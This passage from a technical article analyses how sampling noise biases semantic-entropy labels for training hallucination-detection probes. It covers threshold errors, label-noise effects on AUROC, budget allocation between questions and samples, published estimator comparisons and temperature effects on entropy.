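|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–0 (0) | 4–1 (0.500) | 17% |
| 10 | 9–1 (0.325) | 8–2 (0.500) | 15% |
| 20 | 17–3 (0.423) | 16–4 (0.500) | 11% |
| 50 | 42–8 (0.440) | 41–9 (0.471) | 2% |

The improvement from five samples to ten is small and uneven. At seven samples the chance of a wrong label is 33%, almost twice what it is at five. This happens because the label becomes "high" when the share of dissenting answers exceeds 0.166. One dissenting answer in five is a share of 0.2, which makes the label "high", but one in seven is 0.14, which leaves it "low". The same change helps on the question at 0.9 and 0.1, which should be "low", where the error falls from 41% at five samples to 15% at seven. At these sample sizes, adding a couple of answers partly changes how much disagreement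 counts as high, and this could affect any comparison of sample sizes on a few questions.

### Why the errors gather near the threshold

The chance of a wrong label depends strongly on the question. With the threshold still at 0.45, the binomial calculation gives these error rates for other pairs of probabilities.

| Probability of the less common meaning | True entropy | Correct label | Wrong at 10 samples | Wrong at 50 samples |
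|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.199 | Low | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | Low | 26% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0.423 | Low | 46% | 33% |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | High | 38% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 0.611 | High | 15% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0.673 | High | 5% | Below 0.1% |

A small sample gives a wrong label only if the sampling error is larger than the question's distance from the threshold. Over N samples, the observed share of a meaning with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.3 this is 0.145 at ten samples and 0.065 at fifty. The distance from 0.3 to the critical share of 0.166 is 0.134, which is about 0.9 standard deviations at ten samples and 2.1 at fifty. For p = 0.2 the distance is only 0.034, and even fifty samples have a standard deviation of 0.057. By the same normal approximation, reducing the chance of a wrong label for that question to 5% would take roughly 400 samples. For a question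 right at the threshold, each label has close to a 50% chance however many answers the experimenter draws.

The errors also go in both directions. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, but 26% of the labels for the question whose two meanings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are wrongly "high". For questions with few meanings, random variation in the estimate matters more than its average bias.

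The shortfall may matter even less in practice, because the threshold usually isn't fixed in advance. Kossen and colleagues choose it by splitting the estimated entropies, which already contain the shortfall. If every estimate were too low by 0.05 nats, the best split would move down by 0.05 and the labels would stay the same. The shortfall changes labels only because it is larger for some questions than for others. A question with many rare meanings has a larger shortfall than one with two common meanings, so it can rank lower even though its true entropy is higher.

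This calculation gives a reason to drop training questions with intermediate entropies, as Kossen and colleagues sometimes did, as long as the dropped range includes the threshold. But the filter can only use the estimated entropy. If a question's two answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, ten sampled answers will all agree about 3% of the time. The estimated entropy is then zero, and the question stays in the training set as an apparently clear case of low entropy.

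### Labels that are right on average

The fraction of sampled answers that are correct doesn't have this bias. Like the error rate that Miftakhova and Zaytsev use as a label, it is an unbiased estimate for any N, even N = 1. In Paninski's terms, the model's probability of answering correctly, q, is a polynomial in the probabilities of the meanings, because it is the sum of the probabilities of the correct ones. Unseen meanings cause no bias either, since the fraction is the same whether the wrong answers name one river or six.

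The fraction is unbiased, but it can still be inaccurate for a single question. If q is 0.9, ten samples give a fraction of exactly 1 in 35% of cases, and the entropy estimate is zero in those same cases. Over a thousand such questions, however, the fractions average close to the true value of 0.9, while the ten-sample entropies average close to 0.267 instead of 0.325. Adding questions averages out the random error in both, but only more samples per question reduce the bias in the entropy. This matters for a probe because training combines the labels of many similar questions.

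Labels of this kind need reference answers, but some measures of disagreement can be unbiased without them. Grassberger gives unbiased estimators for sums of whole-number powers of the probabilities. The simplest is Σ pₖ², the chance that two independent answers have the same meaning. The estimate is the share of answer pairs that agree:

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

In the dam example, with counts of 6, 3 and 1, the estimate is (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 0.40, while the true value is 0.355. The estimate from one sample can be off by that much or more, but the average over repeated samples equals the true value whenever N is at least 2. The measure gives rare meanings less weight than entropy does, so the two can rank questions differently.

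None of these guarantees holds once a threshold turns the estimate into a label. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and that the label is "reliable" if more than half of the sampled answers are correct. With ten samples, the chance of five or fewer correct answers, and so of a wrong label, is 15%, even though the fraction of correct answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate. To the nearest percent, the entropy label has the same error rate for the question with answer probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

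## How label errors carry over into the trained probe

Sampling can mislabel both training and test questions. Wrong training labels can push the probe's weights in the wrong direction, while wrong test labels can make a probe look better or worse than it is. In both cases, which questions are mislabeled often matters more than how many.

### Random flips

Errors are easiest to analyze when they have nothing to do with the question. Suppose every truly high question gets the label "low" with the same probability r₁, and every truly low question gets the label "high" with the same probability r₀. If t(x) is the probability that a question with hidden state x is truly high, the probability that it gets the label "high" is

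s(x) = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁) t(x)

With r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.2, s(x) goes from 0.1 to 0.8 as t(x) goes from 0 to 1. As long as r₀ + r₁ is below 1, s(x) rises with t(x), so a probe that learns s(x) ranks the questions in the same order as a probe trained on perfect labels, although its probabilities are off. Random errors average out in this sense because the probe uses one set of weights for all the training questions, and flips unrelated to the hidden state push those weights in no consistent direction.

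Averaging out label errors requires more data. The bound in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) on the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the share of labels that are wrong. Compared with error-free labels, that is about twice as many when 15% are wrong and more than six times as many at 30%.

These results assume that the classifier is flexible enough to represent s(x) and has enough examples to learn it. Kossen and colleagues' probes had far more input features than training examples, so they could fit individual flipped labels. More data may not solve the problem for a linear classifier. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a 2008 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that random flips can leave linear classifiers trained with a large family of convex losses performing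 little better than guessing. That is a worst case, but it means the theory doesn't guarantee that a logistic regression probe will tolerate even purely random errors.

### Errors that depend on the question

Sampled labels are more likely to be wrong for questions close to the threshold. For the two-meaning questions above, the chance of a wrong label at ten samples ranged from 5% to 46%.

In their 2016 paper, Menon and his co-authors also show that this kind of error leaves the best possible ranking unchanged if flips are most likely at the class boundary and become rarer on either side, and if the two classes' flip rates meet a technical condition. Two-meaning questions fit this pattern. As the probability of the less common meaning rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the chance of a "high" label at ten samples rises steadily from 9% to 95%, so a probe that learned these chances would rank the questions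 by their true entropy.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that a linear classifier can tolerate many such flips. The researchers flipped training labels, mostly near the boundary, then trained one to tell handwritten sixes from sevens and tested it on correct labels. Accuracy was 99.6% with almost no labels flipped, 98.7% with 16% flipped, 94.5% with 30%, and 68.7% with 45%. However, they had removed the ambiguous digits beforehand, so the classes were easier to separate than high- and low-entropy questions are likely to be.

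The pattern breaks down when questions differ in their number of meanings. Suppose the threshold is 0.45 nats. Question A has two meanings, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. Its true entropy is 0.423 nats, so its correct label is "low". Question B has one main answer with probability 0.9 and ten rare ones with probability 0.01 each. Its true entropy is 0.555 nats, so its correct label is "high". With ten samples, B gets the label "high" only if at least two of the answers are rare ones, which happens 26% of the time, while A gets that label 46% of the time. A probe trained on unlimited questions like these would therefore wrongly score A above B. Fifty samples per question would correct the order, because B would then get the label "high" a little over half the time and A only 33% of the time.

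Errors of the grouping model can be worse, because more samples don't correct them. Suppose the model answers the question about the launch date of a television service with only the year half the time and the full date the other half, and the grouping model always separates the two. Ten samples then produce the label "high" 98% of the time, and fifty produce it almost always. If the hidden state shows that a question asks for a date, the probe can learn to predict high entropy for date questions, because training doesn't distinguish this pattern from a real one.

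### AUROC measured against wrong labels

For wrong test labels there is an exact formula. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where a is the share of wrong labels among the questions labeled "high", and b is the share among those labeled "low". The distance from chance shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b, whatever the probe.

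Suppose that a probe's true AUROC is 0.85, and that a = 0.10 and b = 0.15. AUROC compares pairs made up of one question labeled "high" and one labeled "low". Both labels are correct in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of pairs, and the probe orders 85% of these correctly. In 22% of pairs exactly one label is wrong, so both questions really belong to the same class and the probe's order agrees with the labels half the time. In the remaining 1.5% both labels are wrong, and the probe agrees with them only 15% of the time. The measured AUROC is

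0.765 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.5 + 0.015 × 0.15 = 0.76

Even a perfect probe would score only 0.875 on this test, so a low score against noisy test labels can understate how good a probe is. The noise also shrinks the differences between probes. A true gap of 0.04 would appear as 0.03, though the better probe would still score higher on average.

The shares a and b depend on class balance as well as on the flip probabilities. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped and half the questions are truly high, a and b are both 0.10 and the factor is 0.80. If only 30% are truly high, a rises to 0.21, b falls to 0.05, and the factor is 0.75. AUROC therefore depends on class balance when the labels are noisy, though not when they are correct.

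Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the same result for scores that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. In the main text, they call the measured AUROC "unbiased" when the errors are independent of the score, but their derivation shows that these errors pull it toward 0.5. The errors do not change the expected order of the methods.

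The formula assumes that mislabeled questions are a random draw from their true class. For example, the truly low questions labeled "high" must be typical of all truly low questions. Sampled labels violate this assumption because the wrong ones cluster near the threshold.

A formula from Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, shows how much this matters. It gives the highest AUROC that any score can reach when each question has its own probability of a "high" label:

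best AUROC = 1 − E[min{s(1 − s′), s′(1 − s)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

Here s and s′ are the probabilities of a "high" label for two questions drawn at random, E is the average over such pairs, and θ is the overall share of "high" labels. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of the six kinds of two-meaning question described above, with the less common meaning at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. With ten samples per label, the best possible AUROC is 0.85, which a probe achieves by ranking the questions by their true entropy. With fifty samples, the best possible AUROC is 0.95.

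For the ten-sample labels in this test set, a is 0.25 and b is 0.21. With these values, the 2015 formula predicts a score of 0.77 for the perfect probe, but its actual score is 0.85. The formula overestimates the drop because the wrongly labeled questions are in the middle of the probe's ranking, where a wrong label lowers the score less than it would at either end. Reversing the formula to correct the measured 0.85 would give a "true" AUROC of about 1.1, which is impossible. Real test sets usually contain some questions far from the threshold, so their ceilings may be higher than in this example, but the correction would still be unreliable.

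Systematic errors can even make the worse of two probes score higher. For example, a test set might have 1,000 questions, of which 300 are truly high and 700 truly low, and the grouping model might label 100 of the low ones, all date questions, "high". A probe that has learned this mistake and reproduces every label has a measured AUROC of 1, although its true AUROC is 0.93. A probe that perfectly separates the truly high questions from the truly low ones has a measured AUROC of only 0.875.

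Santilli and colleagues found a similar effect in tests of error detection. They compared eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of grading the answers. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with the other methods when the grading relied on word overlap or embedding similarity. The errors of these graders depended on answer length, so a score that also depended on length looked better than it was. When a language model graded the answers, the two length counts came last. The language model's grades agreed better with those of human judges on 450 answers. The ranking of the probes also changed markedly with the grader.

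### The soft-target theorem

Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove a more favorable result for their label, which is the share of sampled answers that are wrong. They train with the cross-entropy loss. For a prediction q and a target p, it is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The loss is linear in the target p, because p appears only as a multiplier. The average loss over all the samples that could have been drawn therefore equals the loss for the average target. The target is the share of sampled answers that are wrong, and its average is the model's true probability of error, so noisy targets have the same best prediction as perfect ones. For example, if many questions give the probe nearly identical inputs and the model's error rate on each is 0.4, their ten-sample labels will scatter around 0.4, and the prediction with the smallest total loss will be close to 0.4.

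Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, apply the same argument to training a language model's confidence on its success rate. They also show that the average squared error of the predicted probability is at most half the excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum possible. An excess loss of 0.02 implies a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev's theorem compares the trained probe with the best of the candidate probes that the training could have chosen. It limits how much higher the trained probe's average loss over all questions can be. For m training questions with N sampled answers each, the difference is at most

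2G + 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε) √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2mN) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. G measures how unrepresentative the m questions are of all questions, F is the set of candidate probes and |F| their number, and ε keeps predictions away from 0 and 1. The second term is the price of sampling noise, and it falls as 1/√(mN). Four times as many questions halve it, and so do four times as many samples per question. G doesn't depend on N at all, so it shrinks only with more questions.

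The theorem gives only an upper bound, which may be far above the actual difference, and even the best candidate probe may predict poorly. It assumes a finite list of candidate probes, but a linear probe's weights can take any value, so applying the theorem to linear probes requires an additional argument. The theorem also does not directly bound AUROC.

Even with N = 1, grading a randomly sampled answer right or wrong gives a very noisy but unbiased label. The greedy answer is always the same, so the error in its label never averages out. Miftakhova and Zaytsev give the example of a model whose single most probable answer is correct but which spreads nearly all its probability over many wrong answers. The greedy label is "correct", while the true error rate is close to 1.

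The guarantee depends on the grading. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability u and rejects a correct one with probability v, the average label is v + (1 − u − v)p instead of the true error probability p. When u and v are the same for every question, the questions keep the same order. When they vary, for example because the grader is more lenient with long answers, the probe learns that variation too. Miftakhova and Zaytsev acknowledge that systematic grading errors would break the guarantee.

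### Why the theorem doesn't cover entropy labels

A researcher could divide each entropy by its maximum, ln N, to get a target between 0 and 1, and train on it with the same loss. The loss would still be linear in the target, so the probe would learn the average target. But the average ten-sample entropy isn't the true entropy. For the dam question, the average is 1.02 nats and the true entropy is 1.24, and training on more questions would bring the probe closer to the wrong value.

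The labels can also rank questions in the wrong order. Question B has a higher true entropy than question A (0.555 compared with 0.423), but its average ten-sample estimate is lower (0.314 compared with 0.364). Soft entropy labels therefore reverse this pair, as binary labels do.

With binary labels, the probe learns the chance that ten samples produce an entropy above the threshold. This chance differs from both the entropy and the true label, and it depends on the number of samples, N. For a question whose answers have two meanings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the chance is 62% with ten samples and 69% with fifty, while the true label is "high" in both cases. Binarizing an unbiased share has the same effect.

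The theorem's argument would apply to one reference-free label, the share of answer pairs that agree. This share lies between 0 and 1 and is an unbiased estimate of the true probability that two answers agree, so under cross-entropy the probe would be trained toward that probability. The noise term would fall as 1/√(mN/2) for even N, since N answers contain N/2 independent pairs. None of the six papers in the table above trains a probe on this label. Every error the grouping model makes would still carry over into the label.

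### Dividing a fixed budget

Sampling takes most of the compute, so with a fixed total of B sampled answers, the practical choice is between using more questions (m) and drawing more samples per question (N), where B = mN. A simple model of the probe's error gives an approximate best split.

A label differs from what the probe could predict for two reasons. Questions that look alike to the probe have different true values, with variance τ², and each label has sampling noise, with variance v/N. In linear regression with d weights to determine, the average squared error of the fitted predictions is about d times the variance per label, divided by the number of examples. For an unbiased label this gives

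squared error ≈ d(τ² + v/N)/m = d(τ²N + v)/B

The error grows with N, so it is best to draw one sample per question and use as many questions as possible. Drawing more samples per question reduces only the sampling noise, whereas adding questions reduces both parts of the error.

This changes somewhat when each question requires work besides sampling answers, such as running the model to store the hidden states or finding a reference answer. If that work is equivalent to sampling c answers, the best number of samples per question is √(cv/τ²). For an error-rate label with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 among similar questions, τ² is 0.04 and v is 0.21, so the best number is 2.3 if c = 1 and 7.2 if c = 10.

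Miftakhova and Zaytsev divided their budget differently. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions, but they used only its validation set of 10,570, partly because constructing soft targets for the full dataset was too expensive. They trained on 8,456 of these with ten samples each. With the values above and c = 1, spending the same budget on about 31,000 questions with two samples each would reduce the squared error by roughly a third. They compared sample counts on a fixed set of questions, so their results don't test this prediction.

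Research on human annotators gives similar results. Khetan (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that with a fixed budget it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples repeatedly, provided the annotators are good enough. In *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, the bound for majority votes is the same as for single labels, apart from logarithmic factors that make voting slightly worse.

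*Quantity vs Quality* (2022) reports a result that appears to conflict with this. Of two networks trained on the same examples and repeated labels, the one given only the majority vote for each example did better than the one given every label. But both networks had the same number of examples, so the experiment didn't test whether the extra labels should have gone to new examples. Each example also had one true class, which a majority vote helps to recover. An error rate of 0.4 has no true class, and a majority vote would turn it into 0.

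Entropy labels need more samples because of their bias. One sample always gives an entropy of zero, so N must be at least 2. The average shortfall falls roughly as 1/N, and only its differences between questions do harm. If β/N is the typical size of these differences, then

squared error ≈ β²/N² + d(τ²N + v)/B

The first term falls with N and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

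N = ∛( 2β²B / (dτ²) )

The table below uses a budget of 20,000 sampled answers, which matches Kossen and colleagues' short-answer probes if their 2,000 examples are a total. It assumes β = 1.5, the difference in (S − 1)/2 between questions with five meanings and questions with two. The other values, d = 100, τ² = 0.25 and v = 0.5, are illustrative. The errors are square roots of the formulas, in nats.

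| Samples per question | Questions | Error, unbiased label | Error, entropy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.06 | No usable label |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 1,333 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The best number of samples per question for the entropy label is about 15, and the error changes little between 10 and 20. Kossen and colleagues used ten, which is near the optimum under these assumptions. With d = 1,000 the best number falls to 7, and with β = 3 it rises to 24. The best number grows with the cube root of the budget, so a larger budget should go mostly to new questions. With eight times the budget, the best split is twice as many samples per question and four times as many questions.

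The formula assumes a continuous label, so it is only a rough guide for binary labels, whose errors depend on how many questions lie near the threshold. A systematic grouping error would add a term that neither more questions nor more samples can reduce. That term wouldn't change the best way to divide the sampling budget, but once it is the largest part of the error, the money is better spent on a more accurate grouping model.

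## Experiments on the number of samples and the temperature

The formulas above give the error of an entropy label when the model's real distribution over meanings is known, but for real questions it is unknown. Experimenters therefore either draw many more answers than usual and treat the result as the truth, or check how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Each experiment below tests the teacher score in one of these ways, without training a probe on it.

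### Ten samples against a hundred

McCabe and colleagues compared entropies from ten answers with entropies from a hundred. They used five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p or top-K cut-off. The questions came from HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO (their own set of 131 questions with many right answers). They grouped the answers with a small entailment classifier.

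They tested the plug-in estimate against two estimates that try to account for meanings the sample missed. Both use an idea that ecologists apply to species counts: if many species turn up exactly once in a catch, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. Let f₁ be the number of meanings that occur exactly once among N answers. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is

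Ĉ = 1 − f₁/N

In the dam example, with counts of 6, 3 and 1, only the Missouri occurs once, so Ĉ is 0.9. This happens to be right, since the two rivers that never appeared have a combined probability of 0.1.

The Chao-Shen estimate multiplies each observed share by Ĉ and then adjusts for rarity:

Ĥ = −Σ Ĉp̂ₖ ln(Ĉp̂ₖ) / (1 − (1 − Ĉp̂ₖ)^N)

Here p̂ₖ is the observed share nₖ/N, and the denominator is the probability that N answers include meaning k at least once. The Missouri's adjusted share is 0.09, and ten answers include a meaning that rare only 61% of the time. Dividing by 0.61 increases the Missouri's term to account for similarly rare meanings that this sample missed. The estimate for the dam question rises from 0.898 to 1.057 nats, closer to the true value of 1.238.

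The other correction is McCabe and colleagues' "hybrid". It replaces Ĉ in the Chao-Shen formula with k/|S|, the number of observed clusters divided by an estimate of how many meanings the model can express. For |S| they take the larger of two numbers. One is kN/(N − f₁), which is k divided by the Good-Turing coverage. For the dam question it gives 3.3 meanings instead of five, because it counts 90% of the probability as 90% of the meanings, which is correct only when all meanings are equally likely.

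The other number, from earlier work by Zhen Lin and colleagues, comes from the entailment classifier's probabilities for every pair of answers. These form a table of similarities, and a sum over the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the table gives a count of groups. The count is 3 if the answers fall into three clearly separate groups, but it can be a fraction if the classifier is unsure whether some answers match. When every answer has a different meaning, the Good-Turing formula divides by zero, so the hybrid uses the eigenvalue count alone.

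### Where the corrections help and where they hurt

The following values come from the Chao-Shen formula with ten answers.

| Counts per meaning | Plug-in estimate | Chao-Shen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.325 | 0.526 |
| 8, 2 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 1.057 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.359 | 1.808 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.303 | Undefined |

The Chao-Shen correction is largest for questions with many rare meanings, where the plug-in estimate falls short the most. But it doesn't change the estimate for ten identical answers, and it gives nine-to-one and eight-to-two splits nearly the same estimate. For example, a question whose two meanings have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Its most likely outcome is a nine-to-one split, for which the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the Chao-Shen estimate is 0.2 nats too high. With a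 fixed threshold of 0.45, the correction would raise the share of wrong labels for this question from 26% to 65%. A threshold chosen by the best-split method would rise with the estimates and prevent some of these errors, but the two splits would still have nearly the same estimate.

McCabe and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between each ten-sample estimate and the hundred-sample reference. The ranges below run over the five models.

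| Dataset | Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | About 1,850 | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | About 2,370 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 131 | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 4,719 | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every dataset. On BioASQ it cut the squared error by 52% to 64%, but the remaining squared error of 0.69 to 0.83 still corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 to 0.9 nats. The plug-in estimate, which can't exceed 2.3 nats with ten answers, has a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats on BioASQ.

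These errors are only as reliable as the reference, which is estimated from 100 answers. It can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and by the usual approximation it is about 0.25 nats too low for a question with 50 meanings. McCabe and colleagues defend using 100 answers by showing that, well before the hundredth, each further batch of ten changed the estimated distribution very little. This makes large errors in the reference unlikely for most questions, though such a test would barely detect a long tail of very rare meanings.

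The grouping model is a bigger concern because the reference and the ten-sample estimates rely on the same entailment classifier. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly splitting equivalent answers can raise the entropy. If the classifier keeps treating paraphrases as new meanings, a hundred answers will contain more false clusters than ten, and the reference will be too high. An estimator that predicts many unseen clusters would then score well partly because it predicts the mistakes the classifier would make on further answers. The experiment can't separate this from a real gain in accuracy.

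The hybrid estimate can also be too high. For three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B gave answers in two clusters, one of them very rare, and both clusters appeared among the first ten answers. The hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference, even with a hundred answers. The reference entropies were all below 0.05, so the error was large only in relative terms.

### Better entropies, similar error detection

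McCabe and colleagues also tested how well eleven scores detect wrong answers. For each question, they generated one answer at temperature 0.1 and had GPT-4o-mini grade it. They combined the AUROC values across models and datasets into a ranking with confidence intervals. The hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth. The plug-in estimate, the Chao-Shen estimate and the version of semantic entropy that weights answers by their probability ranked between seventh and eleventh, with no reliable difference among them. So the Chao-Shen correction made the entropies more accurate on all four datasets but did not clearly improve error detection.

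Two scores in the leading group, the eigenvalue count and the hybrid estimate of |S|, are not entropies. Estimating how many different things the model might say worked better than estimating the entropy. An experimenter who only wants to flag wrong answers might therefore do better to change the teacher score than to refine the entropy estimate.

A later comparison supports this. McCabe and Huang built SENECA, an estimator that finds a self-consistent value for the missing mass. It assumes that unseen meanings have a total probability m, scales down the observed shares to make room, and calculates how much probability ten draws from that distribution would be expected to miss. The solution is the m that equals this expected miss. For the dam question, with two unseen rivers, this gives 0.11, close to the true 0.10. In practice, the number of unseen meanings also has to be estimated.

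They first tested SENECA on simulated data, where the true entropy is known, with ten draws from each of 72 distributions. With more than ten equally likely outcomes, the root-mean-square error averaged 1.39 nats for the plug-in estimate, 0.73 for Chao-Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. The James-Stein estimator, another correction, had an error of 1.35, hardly better than the uncorrected plug-in estimate. With ten outcomes or fewer, the gap was much smaller, with an error of 0.33 for the plug-in estimate and 0.25 for SENECA.

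On real answers from five language models and six question sets, these large differences almost vanished. The overall AUROC values of Chao-Shen, James-Stein, SENECA and two other corrected estimators were within about 0.00055 of one another. All five beat plain semantic entropy, but the eigenvalue count ranked first again. One reason, according to McCabe and Huang, is that detecting errors is a ranking task, which doesn't directly test how accurate an entropy estimate is. A correction that raises the estimates for most of the uncertain questions together leaves their order nearly unchanged.

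### Starting from a belief about the entropy

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. Before seeing any answers, the method assigns a belief to every possible distribution over K meanings, through a setting α that acts like α imaginary answers for each meaning. The sampled answers then update the belief. The estimate is the average entropy under the updated belief:

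E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ ((nₖ + α)/(N + Kα)) ψ(nₖ + α + 1)

The sum runs over all K meanings, including those with a count of zero. ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With α = 0.5 and K = 2, ten identical answers give an estimate of 0.15 nats instead of 0, which is sensible because ten answers aren't enough to establish certainty.

The estimate depends heavily on K. For the dam counts of 6, 3 and 1, again with α = 0.5, it is 0.87 nats if K is 3, 1.08 if K is 5 and 1.49 if K is 10. Ciosek and his co-authors therefore learn how often each K occurs from 200 training prompts and average over the possibilities. They also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answers. If the model gave "the Colorado" a probability of 0.4, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.4, so the method discards any distribution that gives it less. This lets the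 method produce a useful estimate from a single answer. For example, if one wording has a probability near 1, the entropy must be near 0.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 800 test questions from each of four datasets. With two samples, the Bayesian estimate raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.04 to 0.11 over the plug-in estimate, with an average gain of 0.07 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. With five samples, the average gain was 0.016. With ten samples, the usual number for probe labels, the gain may be small.

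Ciosek and colleagues' main result is for a version that samples more answers when a question's entropy is still uncertain. In the preprint's abstract, they report that it needs 59% of the samples used by Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. In the abstract published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they give 53%, which is the figure to cite. With a baseline of ten answers per question, that is a little over five on average.

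For probe labels, the saving could be larger or smaller, because equal error detection doesn't imply equally accurate entropies. The stopping rule keeps sampling until the estimated entropy is precise enough, even if the entropy is so far above the threshold that the label is already settled. A rule designed for binary labels would stop once the entropy was almost certainly on one side of the threshold, and would give up on questions too close to it.

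### From two samples to sixteen

Cao and colleagues measured how the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy changes with the number of samples. They tested five Qwen models and two Gemma models on 9,960 TriviaQA and 3,610 NQ questions, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the greedy answers. The table averages their results within each model family.

| Samples | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, NQ | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, NQ |
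|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.763 | 0.736 | 0.836 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.824 | 0.777 | 0.857 | 0.718 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.841 | 0.717 |
| 16 | 0.866 | 0.813 | 0.853 | 0.719 |

Part of the gain from extra samples comes from breaking ties. Two answers can produce only two entropies, 0 and 0.693, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Four answers can produce five values, and eight can produce about twenty. For the Qwen models on NQ, the gain shrinks with each doubling, from 0.040 to 0.022 to 0.015, as expected from sampling error. The gain is uneven on TriviaQA, where going from four to eight samples added 0.009 but going from eight to sixteen added 0.033.

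Extra samples helped the Gemma models little. On NQ, Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 0.725 with two samples to 0.710 with sixteen, so sampling error can't be what limits semantic entropy on those questions. The results also depend on the temperature. Cao and colleagues sampled at 0.5, where answers vary less and a small sample misses less of the variety. The curve could be steeper at temperature 1.

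The choice of score again made up for having fewer samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the eigenvalue count with eight samples reached an AUROC of 0.867, about the same as semantic entropy with sixteen (0.868).

### Why a higher temperature can lower the entropy

Raising the temperature always increases the entropy of a single token choice, or leaves it unchanged. If z stands for the model's raw scores for the tokens and the probabilities are proportional to exp(z/T), then

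dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

where the variance is taken over the tokens with their current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so H can't fall as T rises. It stays the same only if all the tokens that can occur have equal scores.

This rule fails for whole answers. Suppose a model asked who painted a picture starts with "It was" 90% of the time and then names one of 20 painters, all equally likely. The other 10% of the time it answers "Unknown". The entropy of the answer is the entropy of the first choice plus the average entropy of what follows:

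H = H(first) + Σ p(a) H(rest | a)

At temperature 1 this is 0.325 + 0.9 × 2.996 = 3.02 nats. At temperature 2, the first choice becomes 75% to 25% and the 20 painters stay equally likely, so the entropy falls to 0.562 + 0.75 × 2.996 = 2.81 nats. The first choice is more uncertain, but more of the probability now goes to the branch with no further choice. Raising the token temperature can therefore lower the entropy of a sequence.

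Grouping by meaning adds another way for this to happen. Suppose a model can express one answer in ten wordings, each with probability 0.05, and another in a single wording with probability 0.5. If each wording is one token, the semantic entropy at temperature 1 is 0.693, the maximum for two meanings. At temperature 2, the combined probability of the ten wordings rises to 0.76, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.551. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the single wording rises to 0.91, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.305.

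The temperature can therefore change how questions rank by entropy, as well as the entropies themselves. If a model is equally likely to give any of three one-token answers to a question, the question's entropy is 1.10 nats at every temperature. The dam question has an entropy of 1.24 nats at temperature 1 and 0.77 at temperature 0.5. It ranks above the three-way question at the higher temperature and below it at the lower one, so the two questions could swap labels.

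### Entropies measured from temperature 0.3 to 1.4

In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured several uncertainty scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. They used TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), NQ, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). For each score, they calculated the share of questions on which it rose with each increase in temperature.

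| Dataset | Semantic entropy higher at 1.4 than at 0.3 | Semantic entropy rose at every step |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 26% | 4% |
| SciQ | 28% | 3% |
| NQ | 40% | 2% |
| MMLU | 42% | 2% |
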